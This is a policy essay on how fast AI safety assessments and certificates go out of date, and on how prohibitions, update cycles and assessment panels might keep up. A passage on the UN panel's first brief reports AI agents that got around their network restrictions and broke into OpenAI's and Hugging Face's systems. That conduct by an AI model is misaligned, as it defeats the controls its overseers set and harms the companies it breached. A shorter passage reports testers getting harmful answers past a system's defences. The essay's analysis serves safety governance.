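The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model succeeded for the first time, but the network was small and weakly defended. A careful assessor could have concluded then that AI mainly threatened badly protected organisations. On 1 December the institute reported that two newer models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed. That network was hardened, although nobody was actively defending it and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

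An assessment with an evidence cut-off at the end of April and the IPCC's six-month publication lag would have come out at the end of October. Its finding on network attacks would have been correct on the evidence but out of date within about five weeks, and more reviewers wouldn't have prevented that.

Findings also go out of date when companies replace the models that researchers studied. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours of work as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, but it suggests that a study of how much Opus 4.6 helps researchers would already understate how much AI can help them, even though Anthropic released that model only in February 2026.

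Sometimes nobody can repeat the old study. When METR revised its suite in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available.

Tests can also become outdated during an assessment. METR published its enlarged suite at the end of January 2026 and warned about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, a little over three months later. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If an assessment named its tests in the outline, the leading models could pass all of them by the time of the first draft.

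However, an assessor can also overreact to a new result. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast from early 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. A month later METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the paper concluded that the forecast had been too low. But METR's November figure for public models was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. An assessor who rewrote a finding after every striking measurement would make some findings worse.

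### Benchmarks and real work

The strongest challenge to the premise is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models handle work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was wider for the most capable models on 1 September 2026, for which the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

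Naam's target is a set of extrapolated figures rather than METR's own measurements. The figures start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks, which is then converted into a time horizon. Naam acknowledges that critics have questioned this choice of index. These critics have also suggested that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

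But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. The gap is surely real, but its size is uncertain.

The gap between benchmarks and real work affects a timetable differently depending on whether it is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A panel would still have to keep up with the same growth, but from a lower starting point. Naam also argues, however, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, real work takes longer than 3.6 months to double and a panel has more time, though four months of data from one company are weak evidence of how much more.

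Epoch AI's own *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to the slower reading. It found a speed-up on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies have trained their models hard because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

### What a hundredfold increase means

A hundredfold longer time horizon doesn't make an AI a hundred times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. AI progress looks like a gently rising straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but much the same progress shoots upwards when plotted as time horizons. Lewis considers these the same picture with different vertical axes.

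Taking the horizon literally as a scale of capability leads to odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reach a similar conclusion from METR's data. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared that with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

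This is a good reason to avoid phrases like "a hundred times more capable" in an official report. It weakens the argument about timing less, because that argument needs only the order of the models and when they cross a threshold that matters. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better. And no scale is needed to see a change when no model could break into a network in the summer but two models break into it every time by December.

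### How firm the doubling time is

METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, but those times come from a few people's attempts or, for 29% of tasks, from an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the time horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

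That helps anyone planning a timetable, because the growth formula uses the doubling time, not the horizon itself. A 10% error in the doubling time still matters over long periods. It would turn the hundredfold growth over two years into anything from about 65-fold to 170-fold, though that would hardly change a decision about whether two-year-old evidence is good enough.

ErnestScribbler's check covers only the human times, though. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. METR's revision shows that the starting date and the choice of tasks can also change the doubling time by far more than 10%. The range of roughly three to seven months therefore summarizes the evidence on software tasks better than any single figure.

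### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The measurements so far cover only public models, but METR also studied some of Anthropic's data on unreleased ones. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup but found no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). For progress overall, the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

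Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public data allow a milder reading. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains, someone who looks only at released models can make a case for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks that the internal models rule this out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.)

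If Lewis is right that the time horizon grows exponentially as an index like Epoch's rises steadily, then a twofold speed-up in the index would halve the horizon's doubling time, from METR's 3.6 months to 1.8. The horizon would then grow tenfold in the six months between an evidence cut-off and publication. METR's figure may already include some of the acceleration, so this is closer to a worst case than to the expected one.

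*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that better software and more computing power both drive AI progress. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in her simple model their own work would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She guesses that the figure is now about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

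If each speed-up helps to produce the next, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A special report commissioned today would then appear at least a year too late. Her model is simple, she calls the figures very uncertain, and Naam's findings at OpenAI are evidence against it. Both could be right if Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI. Either way, a panel that can study only released models will be further behind than its evidence cut-off suggests, because the companies are already using the next ones.

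### If AI moves much more slowly

Suppose all the doubts are justified and the true doubling time is 24 months, nearly seven times METR's figure. Growth over six months would then be about 1.2-fold, so the IPCC's publication lag would hardly matter. A two-year special report would be one doubling behind. That might be acceptable if someone checked its main findings against the newest models before governments relied on it. The case for new reports every few months would be much weaker.

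A full 78-month cycle would still be too slow. The horizon would grow about 9.5-fold in that time, so a certificate based on the oldest evidence would describe systems that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the latest systems could. The history of the sixth assessment supports the same conclusion without relying on METR's chart.

Replacing models would remain a problem even if capabilities stopped growing, because a new model with the same time horizon as the old one may still behave differently. Slower progress would make new dangerous capabilities less likely, but someone would still have to test each new model.

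Whoever designs the timetable will have to choose it without knowing the doubling time. If they planned for a doubling time of 3.6 months and it was actually 24, they would waste money and reviewers' time on reports that contain little new. It would be far more dangerous to plan for 24 months when the doubling time was actually 3.6, because governments would then treat two-year-old evidence as one doubling old when it was nearly seven doublings old.

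## Decide what is certified, and whether a prohibition stops the clock

A safety certificate could cover one AI system or superintelligence in general, and the two claims would go out of date at very different speeds. The right timetable therefore depends on what is certified. It also depends on what developers may do during the assessment, because even a slow assessment would be acceptable if a prohibition halted progress.

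### Four things a certificate could cover

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the certificate covers | What would make it obsolete | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| One named system | A new attack or prompting method, further training, or a successor | Days to months |
| All systems up to a stated capability | A test that stops measuring the capability well, or a system that scores the same but behaves differently | Months |
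| A method of building or checking systems | A change in how developers build AI, or a case where the method fails | Perhaps a year or more |
| The claim that superintelligence can be controlled | A design that the argument did not consider | Years, if it rests on theory |

A test result on one model goes out of date fastest, even if the developer never changes the model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past a system's defences. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public. A model's abilities can also grow after its release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that a new way of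 prompting an old model could make it perform much better on a critical test.

A certificate for every system below a stated capability would save assessors from starting again with each release. But someone has to decide whether a new system is below that level, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before it is trained. They would prefer to regulate capability, and use computing power only because they can measure it in advance.

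Their draft agreement also includes a list of approved training techniques, which is close to a certificate for methods. Developers could use no other techniques in medium-sized training runs. A finding about a method still applies when a developer releases a new model built in the same way. But the method may stop working as models improve, since the hardest safety problems may appear only in very capable systems.

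A mathematical proof of safety does not expire, but it applies only to the algorithm and the safety requirement it covers. Finke's example is a research agenda to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned and then prove that this algorithm meets a safety requirement. If developers trained a different network, or if the requirement left out some kind of harm, the proof would still be correct but would not show that the system in use was safe. Many developers also treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

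The Statement on Superintelligence seems to require the general claim. That claim would go out of date slowly, partly because it includes so little about any particular system. Even a proof that people can control some superintelligence wouldn't show that they can control the one a company wants to build. A panel could reasonably spend six years on the general claim, but governments would still need a much newer finding about the company's system before they let anyone build it.

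### The case for taking six years

The best defence of a slow assessment is that a prohibition removes the need to hurry. If governments stop all development before the assessors begin, the models that researchers are studying remain the most capable ones. In the growth formula 2^(*t*/*d*), the doubling time *d* becomes infinite, so the growth factor is 1 whether the assessment takes six months or six years. Evidence six and a half years old would still describe current systems. The assessors could repeat doubtful experiments and give small governments longer to comment.

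This reasoning is sound if the prohibition works, even imperfectly. If the assessors could tolerate one doubling of the time horizon over 78 months (a six-year interval plus the publication lag), the prohibition would have to slow progress to about 1/22 of METR's latest rate, or 1/11 of the rate at the slow end of the UN panel's range.

### What a limit on computing power leaves free

Many proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model. Finke also assumes such a limit, but says it would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below what companies commonly use. Developers would keep improving their training data and algorithms.

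Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has historically cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued under a fixed limit on computation, a training run at the limit after two years would produce a model as capable as one that took nine times as much computation when the limit was set. The multiple would be 243 after five years and about 1,260 after six and a half.

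The trend might not continue if computing power grows more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and if computing power stopped growing, the horizon's growth would eventually fade out. They tested one prediction on two families of open AI models, whose time horizons rose with training computation roughly as expected, but they call the evidence limited.

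In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) is much less hopeful about limits. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated how much computation the original researchers used for each. About half would have been possible even if nobody could use more computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with a limit of eight high-end AI chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, although some of these needed many chips for a short time.

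Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work to check that ideas hold up in large models, so the true computing requirements were probably higher. They are also rising, by about 2.5 times a year for innovations that need substantial computation. But researchers with less computing power would probably use it more carefully.

The two papers disagree mainly about whether computing power or ideas hold research back. Whitfill and colleagues assume computing power does, and their model rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research through better software alone. That assumption looks weaker now that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for much of the recent speed-up inside Anthropic. The slowdown in their model would also require a limit on total computing power, because a limit on each training run would let a company keep buying chips and run more small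 experiments.

Some designs would slow frontier AI development rather than stop it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants to slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under that plan an assessment would have more time, but its evidence would still go out of date.

### Restricting research as well

Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to close this gap. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

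They dislike restricting research but think the agreement would fail without such restrictions. If the computation needed to train dangerous systems fell threefold each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

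If this agreement worked as intended, it would come much closer to stopping the clock, but its design assumes that some progress may continue despite the ban. A technical body would therefore keep testing the models that developers are still allowed to train. The head of that body could tighten the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Although the prohibition is designed to hold for decades, all the parties would review the agreement every three years, half the length of a six-year assessment cycle, and even that interval may need to be shorter, according to the proposal.

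How well the agreement works also depends on when it starts. It would let companies keep running existing models, based on a 2025 judgment that those models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much. The proposal warns that if models can do a large part of that research, governments must also control how people use them, which is harder to verify. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a prohibition signed today would already face this problem.

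Scher and colleagues republished the paper without its appendices in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference. The conference version keeps the argument for a prohibition and the outline of how it would work, but adds no separate design. Anyone drafting a timetable needs the longer version, because only it contains the articles on emergency changes, reviews and withdrawal.

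### Outsiders, secret projects and safety research

Even if every signatory fully complied with a halt, other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. In either case, an outsider would catch up long before a six-year assessment ended. The agreement therefore includes export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

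Secret work poses a different problem, because an assessor can't study systems without knowing they exist. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 high-end chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. The proposed agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring. The proposal calculates that 16 chips would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the banned level, which it considers somewhat impractical. During a six-year assessment, however, someone could complete three such two-year runs one after another, and better algorithms would let the last run achieve more than the first.

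Safety research would also continue, and governments would want it to, because its results could eventually justify lifting the ban. The evidence for a certificate would therefore keep changing even if the most capable models did not. A panel with an evidence cut-off every six years could miss a discovery that made superintelligence safe, or one that showed an approved method was flawed.

A strict prohibition may make this research harder. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that safety researchers make only moderate progress while they have to work on weaker precursors. He expects a burst of progress once they can study the real system under controlled conditions. If he is right, some of the best evidence for a certificate would come from a system that the prohibition forbids. Governments could allow one supervised project to build it, but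 that project would then be advancing the frontier again.

The halt would also end on the day governments acted on the certificate. By then, companies might have more chips than when the prohibition began. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether capabilities would then resume growing at their old rate or quickly catch up to where they would have been without a pause. If they caught up quickly, a certificate based on the frozen systems could go out of date within months of taking effect.

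### How a prohibition would end

Finke's paper deals with how these agreements end, which most authors leave vague. It uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens the limits once met. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover what happens if a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. A prohibition that ended with a scientific finding would therefore have little precedent.

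Finke rates the possible conditions on four qualities: accuracy, verifiability, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real risk even when companies or governments try to manipulate it, and verifiable if everyone can tell when someone has met it.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
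|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
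| Conditions to be written later | – | High | – | Medium |

Expert consensus belongs under preparedness. Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, and preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates highly for it. Deciding what to ask the experts is difficult. They could estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might be more cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. It would then have to accept a judgement it disagreed with, so it might refuse to join.

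Governments could instead give the experts a list of narrower problems and loosen the limits as researchers solved each one. A panel could check such solutions more easily and probably sooner. But Finke doesn't think solving any of the paper's examples would be enough to make AI development safe. A survey of experts in the US and China would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

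The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office describes a US bill that does not require consensus. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition is easy to check, but the regulator could meet it before anyone knew how to make the systems safe.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxation that would need governments' approval. If governments couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke includes this right mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

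Five years plus two is about the length of an IPCC cycle, but Finke's organisation would spend that time setting the test, not checking whether anyone had passed it. The recommendation also assumes a limit on computing power alone, so AI would keep improving for all seven years. The four-month notice period is shorter than the IPCC's publication lag, so if a country gave notice because of a new development, an assessment on the IPCC's schedule could not report on that development before the country left.

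The most serious weakness of Finke's agreement is that it would expire if governments failed to agree, even without any finding that AI was safe. A government that wanted the limits gone would only have to reject every proposed condition. The dispute over the seventh IPCC assessment shows how easily talks can stall. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the limits would stay in place by default, because it has no end date and either the US or China could block any loosening. A country could still withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

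So a late verdict keeps the limits in place under Scher and colleagues' agreement but can let them lapse under Finke's. If lifting the prohibition is supposed to require a certificate, the limits have to stay until somebody issues one.

### Which mistake costs more

With that default, a great many people could die because a finding of safety came late. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Over six years that is about 370 million people, and a safe superintelligence might have found treatments for many of them. The old, the seriously ill and the poor lose most by waiting, because they are less likely to live until the benefits arrive or have less to lose by taking the risk.

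Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

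An assessor usually has to choose between building now and building later. On the same assumptions, about 14% of the people alive today would die during a six-year wait. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.5%. If it starts at 10%, a six-year wait would lose more expected years of life than it saved, even if it removed the risk. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress and people caring less about the distant future. In these models, the best delay is often a few years at most, and in several versions it is best to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly to study it before wide use.

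This is a serious argument against taking six years simply because the IPCC does. But it counts only people who are already alive, leaving out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and adds in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and in *full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

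An outdated finding of safety would put everyone at risk, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. It wouldn't always end in disaster, since the newer systems might also be safe, or might fail in small ways that gave governments time to restore the ban. But if it caused extinction, nobody could correct the mistake. A late verdict does harm every day it is delayed, but once it arrives, governments can end that harm for everyone still alive. This difference seems to justify keeping the prohibition while the evidence is in doubt, but not letting the assessment take longer than it needs.

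People who fear delay and people who fear a premature launch therefore both have reason to want a faster assessment. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best policy changes from a fixed launch date to launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. But he assumes that such tests would mostly identify clearly terrible systems and could not reliably tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. Frequent testing would keep a certificate up to date, but tests that crude could still miss a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

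## Option one: interim updates between full reports

An assessment body that can't rewrite its whole report every few months can publish a full report as a baseline, then issue short interim updates on selected changes and incorporate them into the next full report. Two bodies already assess AI in roughly this way. Both publish much faster than the IPCC, but their reports lack most of the features that make an IPCC report hard for governments to disown.

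The gain in freshness is easy to work out. Without updates, the age of a report's evidence reaches *L* + *C*, the publication lag plus the interval between reports. Suppose the body issues *n* evenly spaced updates in between, each with the same lag. On the topics that every update covers, the evidence then never gets older than

*L* + *C* / (*n* + 1)

The table applies this to an annual report with a two-month publication lag. The growth columns show how much the time horizon would grow in the worst case, both at METR's latest doubling time and at the slow end of the UN panel's range.

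| Updates between annual reports | Greatest age of the evidence | Growth at *d* = 3.6 months | Growth at *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 15-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 8 months | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |

The first update reduces the information's maximum age the most. With five updates, the publication lag accounts for half of that age, so cutting the lag matters as much as publishing more often. The lag hardly mattered under a six-year interval. Information on topics that no update covers still gets as old as 14 months, so much depends on whether the authors choose the right topics.

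### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park called for this series. The UK government commissioned the second edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

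Bengio chairs the report and is ultimately responsible for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people who jointly had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel with members from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

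Governments therefore have much less power here than in the IPCC. Their nominees can point out a mistake but can't block a sentence, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) notes that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback on that document too. The companies under assessment are in the same position. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the second edition.

The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026. The lag was about nine weeks, compared with about six months for an IPCC working group report.

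| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | About 8 months |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and what they mean for risk | 15 October 2025 | 8½ months |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 10 weeks |

### What the Key Updates changed

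Bengio and the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, added the updates because they thought AI was moving too fast for a single annual report. For example, when the first edition appeared, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues explained that developers were now using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

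These improvements had come largely without bigger training runs, which may have been the most important news in the update for anyone planning to limit training computation. A government that drafted such a limit in the summer of 2025, relying only on the January edition, would not have known this.

The updates were poorly spaced. Readers waited eight and a half months for the first one and then received three publications in 16 weeks. The November update appeared only days before the evidence cut-off for the second edition, so it was more an early release of the second edition's material than a correction of the first. This seems to have been partly intentional. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely updates ahead of the second edition.

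No Key Update seems to have followed the second edition. The Australian Department of Industry's page for the *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates, and there is no sign of another since then. In the meantime, the longest time horizon of any public model has risen from about five hours to 27, and the newest evidence in the second edition is now a year old. The authors don't have to issue updates at fixed intervals, so a reader can't tell whether they found nothing worth revising or were busy with other work.

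### The UN panel, from resolution to first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer mandate. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025. Besides its annual report, the panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary and update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The panel can have no more than two members of any nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose conflicts of interest. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

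The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, ten months after the resolution and just under four months after that meeting. As with the IPCC, much of the time (here about 60% of the ten months) passed before the authors met. That delay won't recur every year, because the members are already in place. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

To finish on time, the panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presents the text as a broad consensus and doesn't require members to endorse every point in it.

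The Statement on Superintelligence also asks for a "broad scientific consensus", and the panel's approach is one practical way to define it. That kind of consensus would be a weak basis for a safety certificate, though. If no member has to endorse every point, governments can't tell how many of the 40 accept the sentence that says a system is safe. A panel that issued certificates would have to record a vote, or at least the dissents, on that sentence.

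### Assessing an incident within weeks

The panel planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, dealt with a more urgent subject, security breaches by AI agents between May and July. The agents, which OpenAI was training and testing, got around their network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company.

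Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the Hugging Face breach to July, so the brief came out seven to twelve weeks later. That is not much longer than a single round of IPCC review. The agents' activity began in May, about four months before the brief came out.

The panel could work this fast because others had already investigated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies and on an independent investigation by METR. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand a company's records, so it cannot publish an update on an incident until others disclose what happened. If OpenAI had kept the incident to itself, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

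The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, but made no recommendations. These limits probably helped the members agree quickly. They also mean that readers can't tell from the brief whether the risk is low enough, which a certificate would have to establish.

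### Where the speed comes from

Most of the time saved comes from skipping line-by-line approval and the government review that precedes it. The UN panel's findings don't need approval from the UN either, and UN staff support the panel but don't direct its scientific work.

Governments argued about their influence over the panel when they set it up. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, as well as a bigger role in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel would probably be slower today if the developing countries had won, but more governments might feel that its findings were partly theirs.

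A narrower scope also saves time. The Key Updates each covered one part of the baseline, and the UN brief covered one incident. Even the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first had included, to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The UN panel's founding resolution, however, confines it to non-military uses of AI, so it could not assess a military superintelligence project, which may be the kind a prohibition most needs to catch.

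Both bodies also use evidence that the IPCC would normally avoid. The UN panel cites preprints, company blog posts and news stories as well as journal articles, including an Associated Press report of 1 June 2026 that was a month old when the panel published. Waiting for journals would make the evidence older. But a company writing about its own model has the most to gain from a favourable finding.

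Citing a recent report can make evidence look more recent than it is. When the UN panel wrote in July that capabilities were still improving across key domains, it cited the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose evidence ended in November. The evidence for that claim was at least seven months old on publication. The IPCC's synthesis reports have the same problem. The UN panel could fix this fairly easily by stating an evidence cut-off for each main finding. The panel currently gives no cut-off even for the report as a whole, and says only that it reflects the best evidence available at publication.

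Fixed deadlines help too. According to the UK government, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out ahead of a summit in France. The second came out before one in India. The UN panel published its July report five days before a UN conference on AI governance and its September brief as world leaders gathered in New York. Because these dates were set outside the assessments, nobody could delay the work by arguing over the schedule, as governments have done in the IPCC.

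### Reports that governments can disown

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. It is not among the 29 countries that nominated members of the advisory panel, although China is. India and Saudi Arabia, which have both resisted the faster timetable for the IPCC, also nominated members. They had less reason to resist here, since a nomination did not commit them to anything.

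The lack of US support matters because the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, according to an estimate cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An assessment without US support can still be accurate, and American researchers and companies did contribute to this one. But if the same process issued a certificate, the government with the most power to enforce or ignore a prohibition would have no stake in the certificate.

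Governments that did nominate someone aren't committed to the report's contents either. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any government that supported it. The UN panel's July report has a similar disclaimer for the UN. A minister can truthfully say that nobody in the government agreed to any part of an interim update, which they couldn't say of an IPCC summary.

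That is a bigger drawback for a certificate than for a warning. If an update reports that a safeguard has failed, a government can act on it without waiting for others, and any that ignore it are no worse informed than before. But a finding that would lift a prohibition has to persuade the governments most reluctant to lift it. Oweke also points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for an early warning, but not for declaring a system safe.

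### Which earlier findings still stand

An update tells readers what has changed on the topics it covers. If it doesn't mention a finding, readers usually can't tell whether the authors checked that finding and still agree with it or never checked it.

The second edition left this kind of gap when it changed scope. The first edition had findings on bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the second neither repeats nor withdraws. The writers intended the second edition to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's, and the panel's July report does discuss the environment. But the panel didn't review the 2025 findings one by one, so nobody has said which of them still hold.

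Even figures on the same subject can be hard to compare. An announcement in October 2025 gave the length of tasks the best systems could complete as more than two hours, while the second edition, four months later, gave it as about half an hour. The October figure was for tasks that systems complete half the time, whereas the February figure was for tasks they complete reliably, and had risen from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A hurried official comparing the two could easily conclude that AI had become worse.

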